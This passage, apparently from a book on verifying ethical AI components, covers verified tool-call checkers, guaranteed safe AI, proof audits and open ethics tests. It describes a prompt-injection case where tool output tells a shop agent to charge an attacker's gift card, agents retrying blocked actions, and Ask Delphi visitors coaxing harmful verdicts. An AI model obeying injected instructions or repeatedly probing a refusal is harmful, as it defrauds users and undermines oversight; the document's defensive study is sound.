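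In tests with four language models, attackers succeeded 50 to 64% of the time against undefended agents and never against VeriGuard. They also never succeeded against a simpler defence in which a language model checked whether each action complied with the policy, but agents completed roughly 12 to 23 percentage points more of their ordinary tasks with VeriGuard. When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The proof may still catch errors that these attacks didn't exploit, but the benchmark doesn't show that it does.

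### A worked example: has the customer agreed?

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LeanGuard*, wrote both the rules and the checker in Lean. In their main example, a shop's customer asks to exchange an item. A tool returns text in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to charge the price difference to the attacker's gift card. An unprotected agent obeys it. The checker refuses the call under rules that include these:

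```
Allow the exchange only if
  the customer owns the order, and
  the order's status is "delivered", and
  the customer confirmed this exact exchange.
```

Lean verified that, for every policy and every history of events, the checker allows only calls that satisfy the policy's formal meaning. This proof happens once, when developers build the policy. If information is missing or malformed, the checker refuses the call.

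The first two conditions come from the shop's database, but whether the customer agreed depends on a conversation. In the intended design, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the confirmation works only once and only for that item and payment method. In the experiments, a separate language model simulated the screen by reading the conversation and deciding whether the customer had agreed. The proof guarantees that each call that needs a confirmation has an unused, matching one, but not that the model was right to record it.

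To see how this limits the guarantee, consider an invented example in which an agent proposes 1,000 exchanges and customers have agreed to 900 of them. The model overlooks 2% of the real agreements and wrongly finds agreement in 5% of the other 100 cases.

| | Customer agreed | Customer did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges the agent proposes | 900 | 100 |
| Model records consent, so the checker allows the exchange | 882 | 5 |
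| Model records no consent, so the checker blocks it | 18 | 95 |

The checker follows its rule in all 1,000 cases. No exchange goes through without *recorded* consent, but five go through without *actual* consent. In general:

```
actions without consent = proposals without consent
                          × rate of wrongly recorded consent
```

The verified checker doesn't reduce either factor. If attackers got the agent to make 2,000 proposals without consent, about 100 would pass. If the model's errors were independent, an agent that tried the same forbidden exchange ten times would have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Agents do retry blocked actions. In the experiments, one small model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions when it received refusals without explanations.

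The proof is still valuable because it rules out other ways the same harm could happen. The agent can't declare that the customer has agreed, reuse an old confirmation, or change the payment card afterwards. The remaining risk depends on how often the model records consent that the customer didn't give, which developers can measure. To show with 95% confidence that this error rate is below 1 in 1,000, they would need to test about 3,000 representative conversations in which the customer did not consent, and find no errors. A confirmation button would remove the language model from this step, although a customer could still press it without understanding the question.

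In a benchmark of customer-service tasks, agents without the checker made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect in 1,390 task attempts. With the checker they made none, which follows from the design, because the checker enforces the same rules that define a forbidden call. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when refusals came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

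Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge the calls that the checker allowed. It flagged 182, and in 71 it disputed a consent the system had recorded. The judge saw only the conversation and makes mistakes too, so the flags aren't a count of errors. But an audit found some real errors, including an approval that ignored the customer's payment limit.

A second benchmark tested deliberate attacks. The success rate of attacks made directly through the agent's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, mainly because the agents had no permission to change records. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded against protected agents, the checker never allowed a call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount, a manipulated diagnosis or a drug recommendation that ignored an allergy.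 This is a serious gap for care robots and medical assistants, which can do much of their harm through what they say.

Refusing a call may also leave the user without help, just as a veto alone could not have kept the Asimov robot's human out of danger. Sankar and colleagues therefore wrote a search that looks for a similar call with a proof that the rules allow it. In 252 recorded refusals caused by wrong details in the call, the search found an allowed call 88 times, most often one that sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these corrected calls, so the effect on real tasks is unknown.

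### Do the rules achieve their purpose?

A verified checker enforces its policy correctly even if the policy is bad. *Tether* (2026) addresses part of this problem with proofs about the policy itself. The user states a property that must always hold, for example that secret data never reach the text the agent reads. A language model then tries to write a proof that the policy ensures this for action sequences of any length, and Lean checks the proof. The user may instead get a counterexample, a sequence of permitted actions that leaks the secret. The test policy has 24 rules plus many exceptions, enough for people to overlook how they interact.

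Someone still has to translate the policy from ordinary language into enforceable rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) compares agents with operating systems, whose security rules refer to a fixed list of operations such as opening a file. An agent turns a user's wishes directly into tool calls, with no intermediate layer that gives terms like "private" or "necessary" an exact meaning. Reliable automatic translation remains an open problem. For LeanGuard, an AI tool drafted the rules and people corrected them.

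### Guaranteed safe AI

The checkers described so far decide whether an action is permitted. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a more ambitious approach, in which a proof would also cover the action's effects on the world. In their approach, a world model describes what could happen after each output of the AI system, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier checks each output against both before it takes effect.

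For a care robot, the world model might describe how people and the robot move. The specification might require the chance of a collision in the next second to stay below one in a million. The robot could then make only movements that the verifier had shown to meet this requirement.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and the physical world isn't one. Engineers verified software on the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. A model that could predict harm to people would also have to include their bodies and minds, and nobody could collect the data to set it up. In 2022, one of the most advanced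 simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Dickson also doubts that anyone can specify harm. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, so even "don't spread misinformation" has no clear formal meaning. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar argument about biology in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and adds that verified software is worthwhile but can't replace other work on AI safety.

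A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposals are often narrower. Proving that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain listed pathogens doesn't require a simulation of the human body. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal mainly by arguing that a world model can be reliable without being exact. It may leave many possibilities open as long as it never excludes something that could happen. Specialists call such a model a sound overapproximation.

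The Asimov robot's straight-line simulation isn't sound in this sense, because it excludes a person who turns. A sound model could assume only that a person moves at no more than, say, 2 metres per second in any direction. After one second the person is within 2 metres of where they started, and the robot can avoid that whole area. After ten seconds the area has a radius of 20 metres, which covers most homes, so the robot can't move. Such guarantees are therefore most practical over short periods.

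Defenders of this approach accept this limitation but argue that short guarantees are useful if the system renews them constantly. Before each step, the verifier would confirm that a simpler backup controller could still bring the machine to safety. A runtime monitor would compare the world model with events and switch to the backup if the two diverged. Defenders also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that outsiders can at least examine the assumptions in this one because they are written down.

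These replies are fairly convincing for collisions and temperatures, but much less convincing for the harms that an ethical component must often judge. A critic commenting on the defence asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. If the model allowed for every possible reaction to a sentence, the system could not be permitted to speak. Another comment on the same post called the claim that useful models of this kind are feasible "risible", but supported runtime monitoring.

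Guaranteed safe AI remains mostly a research programme, though its defenders point to related methods already in use in aviation and railways. One obstacle has shrunk, because language models now write proofs for systems like Tether. Dickson had expected AI to be of little help with verification until it was too late. The verified checkers of 2026 resemble a small version of guaranteed safe AI. Their world model is little more than a database and a log of past actions, and their specification is a few dozen rules about tool calls, with no formal definition of harm.

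## Publishing a proof and having outsiders check it

To people outside the development team, a proof is the developer's claim that a model checker or theorem prover accepted it. To judge that claim, they need the material behind it and a way to test it. Computer scientists have also disputed whether a proof about a program should persuade anyone at all, and the two classic objections point to what an outsider should check.

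### Do program proofs deserve belief?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem after others have read the proof, restated it in their own terms, generalized it and used it in further work, not just because somebody has written a proof down. This process exposes errors, though sometimes slowly. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object and exchanged proofs, but neither could find a mistake in the other's. The Japanese group went back to reconsider only after a third group had backed the American result.

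De Millo and colleagues argue that proofs about programs get no such attention because they are long and dull. Nobody is eager to tell a colleague about one, and since nobody really reads them, people can only believe them blindly or not at all. Real programs also keep changing, and their specifications are complicated.

In a note on his 1979 *Letter to the Editor*, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport says the article he was responding to made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a naive belief in verification.

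Mechanical checking has since answered part of the objection. The kernel of a theorem prover checks every step, so it no longer matters much that people find the steps boring. When the program changes, the developer can rerun the proof and see where it fails. People even reuse some formal proofs, which De Millo and colleagues thought impossible. For example, LogiKEy's users build on logics that others have entered.

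But somebody still has to read what the proof establishes. For the robot that follows Asimov's laws, this is a few lines of logic and a list of assumptions, short enough that outsiders can focus their debate there.

### Can a proof cover a machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). He distinguished algorithms, which are logical structures, from programs, which make physical machines do things. One can prove facts about an algorithm, but what a machine will do when it runs a program is an empirical matter, like whether a bridge will stand. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory.

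The reaction was furious. In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, researchers complained that Fetzer had misrepresented their goals, because verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee. The logician Jon Barwise noticed that this was a retreat from earlier claims. *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) quotes C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had written that pure deduction from a program's text can in principle reveal all the consequences of running it.

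Barwise answered that a proof of correctness concerns a mathematical model of the computer. Engineers apply theorems about models all the time, and the conclusions carry over to the extent that the model fits. He called the mistake of confusing the model with the computer the Fallacy of Identification. He thought models of computers were better than most, since people build the machines and know how they work.

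That defence works less well for an ethical component, because the component's proof often depends on a model of how people walk around a room as well as a model of the processor. The processor model is usually excellent, but the model of people may be poor, so Fetzer's gap can be wider there.

Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, replies that the argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, still test the code that its proof takes for granted, configurations the proof doesn't cover, timing, and whether the verified functions do what people intended. Paulson adds that tests can't replace the proof either. A driver can judge a car from a short trip, he says, but a computer system may be like a car that drives beautifully and explodes if exactly 26 leaves blow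 underneath it.

### Proofs that nobody has read

In late 2025, Kleppmann (2025) guessed in *Prediction* that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write proofs about real systems, and observed that AI coding assistants were becoming good at it. By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with machine-checkable proofs. Taylor (2026) notes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that anyone can download these proofs and verify them within minutes.

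De Millo and colleagues expected confidence in a proof to come from understanding it. With the AI proofs, a reader can be sure that a theorem is true without knowing why. Lipton (2019) looked back at the 1979 article in *a polemical overreach* and still held that a proof should show why and how something is true.

When people can't follow a machine-checked proof that settles a well-known mathematical problem, they mostly lose insight. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the question means, so the proof still answers the question they asked. But an ethical component's specification is new, perhaps a week old, and the AI system that wrote the proof may also have written the specification. Outsiders don't need to understand every step of the proof, but they do need to understand the statement it proves, because machine checking doesn't show whether that statement means what people intended.

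Someone who understands the argument will also notice if a proof that a robot protects people never uses any fact about people. Even if nobody has read the proof, a reviewer can catch some of these problems by removing one assumption at a time and rerunning it. If the proof still succeeds without an assumption that ought to be essential, the statement it proves is probably weaker than it looks.

### What to release

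A published paper rarely contains everything needed to repeat a proof. The Asimov robot has one of the more complete public records. The last column of the table describes what Bremner and colleagues provide.

| Material | What a reviewer needs it for | The Asimov robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, with priorities, exceptions and thresholds | Judging whether the specification captures them | In the paper |
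| Specification, as the checker reads it | Seeing exactly what the proof establishes | Formulas in the paper; verification work in a branch of the AJPF repository |
| Code, including any translator | Comparing the model with the program | Robot program, BDIPython library and AJPF, all archived |
| Environment model | Finding situations that the proof leaves out | Assumptions in the paper, with informal proofs in a supplement |
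| Tools, versions and settings | Getting the same result | Archived checker; the paper also gives the computer and operating system |
| Proof files or search results | Comparing the rerun with the original | Running times and numbers of states |
| Known limits | Knowing what not to conclude | Discussed in the paper |

The data from the demonstrations are in a separate university repository. The paper's data and code statement includes no Java version or instructions for running the proof, so a reviewer would have to look for this information in the repositories. Without it, getting an old tool to start can take days.

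An archived copy matters because working repositories change. BDIPython was still under active development when the paper appeared, so Bremner and colleagues archived the version they had used under a permanent identifier. They also gave an address for MCAPL, the framework that contains AJPF, but Dennis and Fisher gave a different one five years later. Anyone who uses the current version of MCAPL may check the robot with a tool that has changed since the proof.

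If a component has learned parts, the release also has to include the trained network and the data for testing it. If the proof was written for a theorem prover, the release should include the libraries that the proof imports, since a later version of a library can break the proof or change a definition.

### Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

Most people affected by a robot have no use for a repository. IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, addresses this by setting separate requirements for five groups: users, the general public, certification agencies and auditors, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. The standard was still a draft when Bremner and colleagues wrote their paper. Dennis was a member of the standard's working group.

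For each group, the scale runs from 0, which means no transparency, to 5. The levels for users are:

1. The user gets accessible information about how the system works, with examples of what it will do.
2. The user gets interactive training material for rehearsing particular situations.
3. The user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
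5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

Level 3 corresponds to the "Why did you do that?" button that Charisi and colleagues proposed, and level 4 to their idea of asking the robot about hypothetical situations. The other groups have different requirements, for example design documents for certifiers and recorded data for investigators, so a care robot might reach level 4 for its users and level 1 for investigators.

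An outsider can test such requirements fairly easily, because a feature like the button is either there or not. Investigators might get data like that from the Asimov robot's recorder. About once a second, it stores the time, the component's beliefs, the rule the component applied, the results of any comparisons and the robots' positions.

The standard is most useful for deciding who should get which part of the release. A high level doesn't mean that anyone has verified the rules or that the rules are good, since a robot could explain a terrible decision clearly and immediately.

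### Showing that the released system is the checked one

Even if a reviewer has checked everything in the archive and is satisfied, the robot in somebody's kitchen may run different software. A later update may have changed a rule, or the developer may have sent the reviewer a cleaner version than the one it installed.

Reproducible builds address this problem. A build turns source code into the files that a machine runs. Normally, two builds of the same source differ slightly, for example because each file contains the time of its creation. If developers remove such differences and specify the exact version of every tool, anyone who repeats the build gets identical files. They can check this by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash.

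The reviewer builds the software from the checked source and publishes its hash. The owner, a regulator or an investigator calculates the hash of the software in the robot. If the hashes match, the robot almost certainly contains the same software that the reviewer built.

The hash has to cover both the program and its settings, such as the Asimov robot's danger thresholds. For a Python program, it should also cover the interpreter and libraries. Altered software could report the expected hash, so somebody has to read the hash out through hardware that the software can't control.

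Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, observes that proprietary operating systems now commonly have reproducible builds, whereas the leading AI models have nothing comparable. A company may offer a different model under the same name from one day to the next. Tang proposes that each version carry a hash in its name and that the provider run it so that the same input always gives the same output, which would let an outsider repeat a test and expect the same result. This would be useful for any ethical component that relies on a remote language model's judgements, because otherwise the developer may not know that the model has changed.

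### Where outsiders have found faults

Only a few verified systems have undergone serious outside examination, and none of those discussed below contains an ethical component. They are still the best available evidence of where faults remain after a proof.

VIPER was a microprocessor from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of Britain's Ministry of Defence. Its designers kept it simple to make it easier to reason about, and its promoters described it as formally verified for uses in which a failure could kill. The proof had to connect a description of what each instruction does to the chip's logic gates, through several intermediate levels. Avra Cohn of the University of Cambridge completed the first step but only part of the second, which went down to the chip's main blocks. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn used the project to discuss the limits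 of such proofs and praised the designers for planning the verification from the start.

Brock and Hunt (1991) examined the claim as outsiders in *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor*. They acknowledged the great effort behind it but found insufficient evidence that anyone had proved that the gates implement the top-level specification. They established that the claim was exaggerated, which a buyer could not have discovered by testing the chip. *VIPER project*, an account of the work, reports that most problems arose between one description and another, such as the English description and its formal version.

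CompCert, a compiler, has a better record. Compilers translate programs into machine code, and CompCert's developers proved that most of its translation preserves a program's meaning. Researchers at the University of Utah published tests of it in 2011. Their tool, Csmith, generates random programs, compiles each with several compilers and runs the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. According to a blog post by Keles, they found 79 bugs in GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof. They also found about 200 in its rival LLVM.

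Outside testers found only a handful of bugs in CompCert, a formally verified C compiler. The bugs were in the unverified part that reads the source program and in the description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. In tests that took about six years of computing time, they found no wrong translation by the verified part. Paulson takes this as evidence that people don't find bugs in verified code.

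In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or provide a service. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results:

| Where the bugs were | Number |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, files and operating system | 11 |
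| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One of the bugs in the tools could make a program pass as verified when the proof had not succeeded.

Ethical components are vulnerable in the same places. The connecting code includes any software that labels a landing site as empty or a customer as having agreed. The specification is more likely to be wrong than a compiler's, because people disagree about ethics more than about what a C program means. A reviewer with two weeks should spend most of that time on these parts and very little on the individual proof steps.

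### A reviewer's procedure

The checks below start with the quick, mechanical ones and then move to those that need judgement. The examples come from the Asimov robot because so much of its record is public.

The reviewer starts by rerunning the proof on a clean computer, using only the released files. With two plans, each law should take about a minute to check, and the search should again visit 1,192 states. A different state count means the reviewer has a different model, even if every law passes. The reviewer should also test an obviously false claim, such as that the component never chooses plan 1. If the tool accepts it, the tool's other results can't be trusted.

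A second checker, preferably one that shares no code with the first, guards against subtler faults in the tool. Two plans give only 216 combinations of inputs, so a few dozen lines in any programming language could apply the robot's ranking to all of them. This would check only the ranking, whereas AJPF also models how the component updates its beliefs and selects rules. For a theorem prover, a second prover serves the same purpose.

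Next, somebody has to compare the formal statement with the plain-language rule. It helps to translate each formula back into words before reading the developer's explanation. In the paper by Bremner and colleagues, this reveals an inconsistency in the notation as well as the mismatched formulas mentioned earlier. The text uses t1 ≺ t2 to mean that plan t1 is preferable to plan t2, but the formal definition reverses this, making t1 the plan that leaves the human closer to danger. Of the three laws' formulas, only the second is right under the text's meaning, and only the first is right under the formal definition.

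The reviewer then looks for empty proofs, which succeed whatever the component does. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives the extreme case of a specification logically equivalent to "true", which any program satisfies by a one-step proof. Real examples are harder to spot. When the Asimov component chooses a plan, its rules add a belief called `current_task`, but the three printed laws refer to a belief called `current_plan`. If the checker's input files contained the same mismatch, the component would never hold the belief used in the laws, and all three laws would pass, including those that are printed wrongly. The property that the component eventually chooses something uses `current_task`, so it would also pass and would not reveal the mismatch.

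This is probably only a slip in the paper, and the archived files should show whether it is. A general test is to ask the checker to prove that the "if" part of a law never comes true. That proof should fail, because if it succeeds, the law never applies.

Inserting deliberate faults tests the specification, the model and the tool together. The reviewer changes the component, predicts which properties should fail, and reruns the proof. These predictions follow from the robot's ranking of plans:

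| Deliberate fault | Should fail | Should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Obedience ranks above the human's safety | First law | Second and third laws |
| The robot's safety ranks above obedience | Second law | First and third laws |
| The component ignores the robot's safety | Third law | First and second laws |
| The component never records a choice | "Eventually chooses a plan" | All three laws |

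With two plans, the whole table would take about 15 minutes at the published speeds. If a fault goes unnoticed, part of the chain is broken, and the reviewer has a small example to help find which part.

Finally, the reviewer challenges each assumption by asking what would make it false and whether anyone would notice. For the Asimov robot, an assumption would fail if two plans had exactly the same walking distance or if there were a fourth plan. If the developers have no answer, they should list the assumption among the published limits and perhaps check it with a runtime monitor.

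Challenging the assumptions can also improve the proof. Even with its transitivity assumptions, the environment model for three plans allows plan 1 to be better than plan 2 on some measure while plan 3 ties with both. The thresholds rule this out, because two plans tie only if both are good enough. If plan 3 ties with both plan 1 and plan 2, all three are good enough, so plans 1 and 2 also tie.

Adding this fact leaves 13 of the 19 possible sets of answers to each question about safety or orders. This reduces the search from the 246,924 combinations that transitivity alone leaves to 13³ × 6² = 79,092. The transitivity of the overall ranking also now follows from the comparisons, so it no longer needs to be assumed. An outsider who spent an afternoon with the published definitions could have suggested adding this fact.

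The reviewer's report should give the hash of the version examined, the result of each step, and anything left unchecked. Otherwise, readers may assume that a reviewer who only reran the proof also examined the rules.

### Reasons for secrecy

Developers may have good reasons to withhold some of the material, most commonly to protect trade secrets, but also for fear of liability. Bremner and colleagues argue that recorded data have real value only if outsiders can examine them, and that this outweighs fears about liability.

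The commercial argument against publishing an ethical component is often weak. A ranking of three laws has little value to a competitor. Software that recognizes objects or controls movement is more likely to be valuable, and if the ethical component is separate, the developer can publish it without releasing that software. The argument is stronger if the component's judgement comes from a network that was expensive to train.

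Security is a more serious concern. Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield showed in 2018 that a small alteration can make an ethical robot behave harmfully. A component that can predict what will hurt a person in order to prevent it already contains much of what a harmful machine would need. Charisi and colleagues also warn that people may build machines to act unethically or induce them to do so.

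Winfield nevertheless co-wrote the paper on the Asimov robot, which appeared a year later with the robot's complete code. This isn't a contradiction, because an attacker must be able to change a particular robot's software to alter it, and keeping the proof secret does little to prevent that. Signed updates and a hash check at every startup protect the robot better. Publication does help someone build a harmful robot from scratch, but for a simple component the idea is already public and the code is easy to write.

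Knowing the rules can also help people manipulate a robot without altering it. Anyone who knows that the Asimov robot puts human safety first can interrupt its work by walking towards something dangerous. A bystander could learn this by watching the robot, so secrecy would offer little protection here too.

Taylor, who heads Axiomatic AI, discusses a similar objection, that publishing safety tests shows adversaries what to evade. He replies that cryptographers settled this question decades ago, since the algorithms that protect US government systems are public and people trust them partly for that reason. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because a public cipher still has a secret key and an ethical component has nothing equivalent. A developer can reasonably delay publishing a specific way to deceive the robot's sensors until it has fixed the weakness, as software companies do with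 security holes, but this doesn't justify hiding the rules.

### Giving partial access

If full publication is impossible, the developer can publish the rules, the specification, the environment model and the known limits, and let an outside reviewer examine the code in confidence. The public can then debate what the component is supposed to do, and has to trust the reviewer only on whether the code meets the specification. The developer can also publish a hash of the reviewed code to tie the report to that version.

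Tang describes several technical tools for checking claims about AI models that developers of ethical components could adopt. A test can run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that records the test's inputs and outputs and certifies the record. The developer can also deposit an exact copy of the system with a third party, which releases it at an agreed time so that people can check the earlier claims. Until then, a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the model.

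Each of these methods still requires some trust. With a protected processor, outsiders must trust its manufacturer. They can't inspect a deposited copy until its release date, so the copy does little to help anyone the robot injures before then. A zero-knowledge proof can establish that the robot's component chose plan 2, but not that plan 2 was the right choice. None of these methods lets an outsider notice that a formula is backwards, because that requires publishing the formula.

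When a review is confidential, its findings may also reach only the developer. Cohn's critical report on VIPER reached the government laboratory in May 1988. According to a press article that Windley (1990) circulated by email, Charter Technologies, which promoted the chip commercially, claimed that it was not shown the findings until mid-1989. The criticism surprised another company, Teknis, which had worked with VIPER for 18 months. A contract for an outside review should therefore name the people who will receive the report, including those who will rely on the system, and say when they will receive it.

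## Organising an open test of ethical judgement

A proof can show that an ethical component follows its rules, but people may still disagree with its judgements. An open test can reveal this disagreement, but such tests are uncommon. According to Dyoub and Lisi, most work on building ethics into machines is evaluated only informally or not at all.

### Choosing a claim to test

The organiser needs a claim that the results could refute, such as "When a person living alone falls and refuses help, at least 80% of older people and at least 80% of carers find the care robot's decision acceptable." This specifies a situation, the people whose opinions count and a threshold, whereas "The care robot behaves ethically" is too vague to refute. The organiser should publish the claim before anyone sees the results, because it's tempting to lower a threshold that the robot has just missed.

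Most of the other decisions depend on the claim the test is meant to support. Estimating how often the component fails in use requires cases that resemble use, but letting inventive people attack it is a better way to find as many faults as possible. Three well-known projects used very different designs, and readers can easily draw conclusions from the results that those designs don't support.

### Five ethicists and 28 questions

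Anderson and Anderson's program GenEth learns ethical principles from pairs of actions. *GenEth* (2014) argues that ethicists will often agree about what a machine should do, because people agree more readily on how machines ought to treat us than on how we ought to treat each other. The paper therefore proposes an "ethical Turing test", in which ethicists and the program judge the same dilemmas. The program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicists'.

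Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas, including reminding patients to take their medication. Of their 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched GenEth's.

This is a good result for a first attempt, but about 60% of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, so only about 11 were new. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project. Anderson and Anderson expected more agreement if they reworded the questions to emphasise the ethically relevant features. They were probably right, but a robot in somebody's home has to identify those features itself.

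The 140 answers are also not independent, because if GenEth gets a question badly wrong, all five ethicists will probably reject its answer. The sample for judging how GenEth handles new cases is about 11.

The figure of 88% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the ethicists agreed with each other. A program that matched 80% of their answers would have achieved the highest possible score if they had split four to one on every question, but if they had been unanimous, it would have been wrong, in their view, on one question in five. Organisers should report agreement among the ethicists as well as agreement between the ethicists and the program.

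*Against the moral Turing test* (Arnold and Scheutz, 2016) objects to any use of imitation as a standard. A machine could pass by deception or with poor reasoning, and people's answers may be worse than what the machine could achieve. The paper recommends verifying that the machine's reasoning is transparent and accountable. This is a good argument against relying on such a test alone, but verification alone isn't enough either, since the smart home followed its rules and still left people in a fire.

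### Ask Delphi

Delphi, which learned from human judgements, had a much more public test. In *Delphi* (2021), Jiang and colleagues reported that human judges accepted 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for the language model GPT-3 without special training. In October 2021 they opened Ask Delphi, a website where anyone could type in a situation and get a moral verdict.

Visitors soon got terrible answers from Delphi. When somebody asked whether to commit genocide if it made everybody happy, it replied "you should". An early version that compared two situations rated being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman, and being straight as more acceptable than being gay. Visitors could also reverse a verdict by adding a pleasant-sounding phrase to the question.

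These failures are compatible with the 92.1% accuracy, which the developers had measured on questions much like those in the training data. Many visitors were instead trying to break the model, so their results show which kinds of failure were possible but not how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

Delphi's developers strengthened its safeguards against racist and sexist answers. They also made visitors tick boxes to acknowledge that it was a research prototype and might give offensive answers. Later they had people judge tens of thousands of the visitors' questions, many of them about race or gender, and trained an updated model on the results. The public test therefore led to repairs, though mostly for the kinds of question visitors had asked.

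Critics also objected that Delphi's website presented its answers as verdicts, when they were predictions of what American crowd workers would say about a situation. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat et al., 2022) argued that averaging people's opinions doesn't produce ethical knowledge.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) describes Delphi more carefully, as a system for predicting the moral judgements of US participants. Delphi's developers concluded that it handled new situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but had limited cultural awareness and was susceptible to pervasive biases. They saw promise in combining learned judgements with explicit moral rules, an idea they took from the philosopher John Rawls.

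### Forty million choices about cars

The Moral Machine was a website about driverless cars whose brakes had failed. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session and chose who should die in each. The dilemmas varied in features such as the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

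The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing a young character was 0.49 higher than that of sparing an old one, so people chose the young about 75% of the time. This preference was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

The Moral Machine measured what people prefer in artificial dilemmas where every outcome is certain. It had no ethical component to test. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) used the choices of 1.3 million visitors to the site to build a program that predicts how they would vote on a new dilemma.

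The visitors had also selected themselves. Most were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. A large sample doesn't correct this. Suppose half the population is young, and 80% of younger people and 40% of older people prefer some option. The correct figure is then 60%. If 90% of the visitors are young, the survey will give 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76%, and forty million answers will only make the 76% more precise. An organiser who recorded people's ages can reweight the answers to recover the 60%, but this works only for recorded traits, and only if the older visitors are typical of older people.

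The format of the questions also affected the answers. Visitors had to pick a victim, so they couldn't say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) offered equal treatment as an option, and most people chose it.

A representative survey with better questions would still only measure opinion. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out any distinction by age or sex when an accident is unavoidable. A car that spares the young over the old would match the preference of most visitors to the Moral Machine but break this rule. Either the commission or the majority could be right, and a more accurate survey wouldn't show which.

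### How many cases are enough

If the claim is about how often the component fails, the organiser needs to know how many cases to test. Let *p* be the true failure rate. The probability that *n* independent cases produce no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n                        because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p
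```

With 300 cases and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, and with 3,000 cases it is 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases.

The 1% means that a component that fails once in 100 cases would have had only about a 5% chance of passing all 300. It isn't an estimate of the failure rate, which may be zero. Even a 0.1% failure rate may be too high, because a care robot that makes 20 such decisions a day could still fail about seven times a year.

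One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. For 300 cases, that means 1.6% and 2.1%.

The formula is valid only if the judges recognise every failure and the cases are independent. If the judges miss one failure in five, the bound for 300 cases rises from 1% to 1.25%. If an organiser writes 30 versions of each of ten scenarios, changing only people's names, a rule-based component will treat all 30 versions of a scenario alike. The test then effectively has only ten independent cases, and the exact bound is 26%.

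The formula's most important assumption is that the cases are a random sample of the situations the component will meet, so it fails when volunteers pick them. Suppose that 4% of a care robot's real decisions involve a confused user, and that it gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its true failure rate is 2%. If the volunteers are mostly students who never think of confusion, they might submit 300 cases without a failure, and the formula would put the rate below 1%. Submitting 3,000 such cases would lower that bound to 0.1% without changing the true rate.

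Hostile volunteers cause the opposite error, an overestimate of how often the component will fail in ordinary use. If they make it fail in 60 of 300 cases, as Ask Delphi's visitors might have done, that doesn't mean it will fail 20% of the time in somebody's home.

The organiser should keep two collections of cases. The first is a random sample from records of real situations, such as a care service's logs, and is used to estimate the failure rate. Volunteers supply the second, which is used to find faults and can't be used to estimate that rate. Rare but serious situations need a separate sample, because 300 randomly chosen moments in a care home may not include a single fall.

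### Testing robots and vehicles

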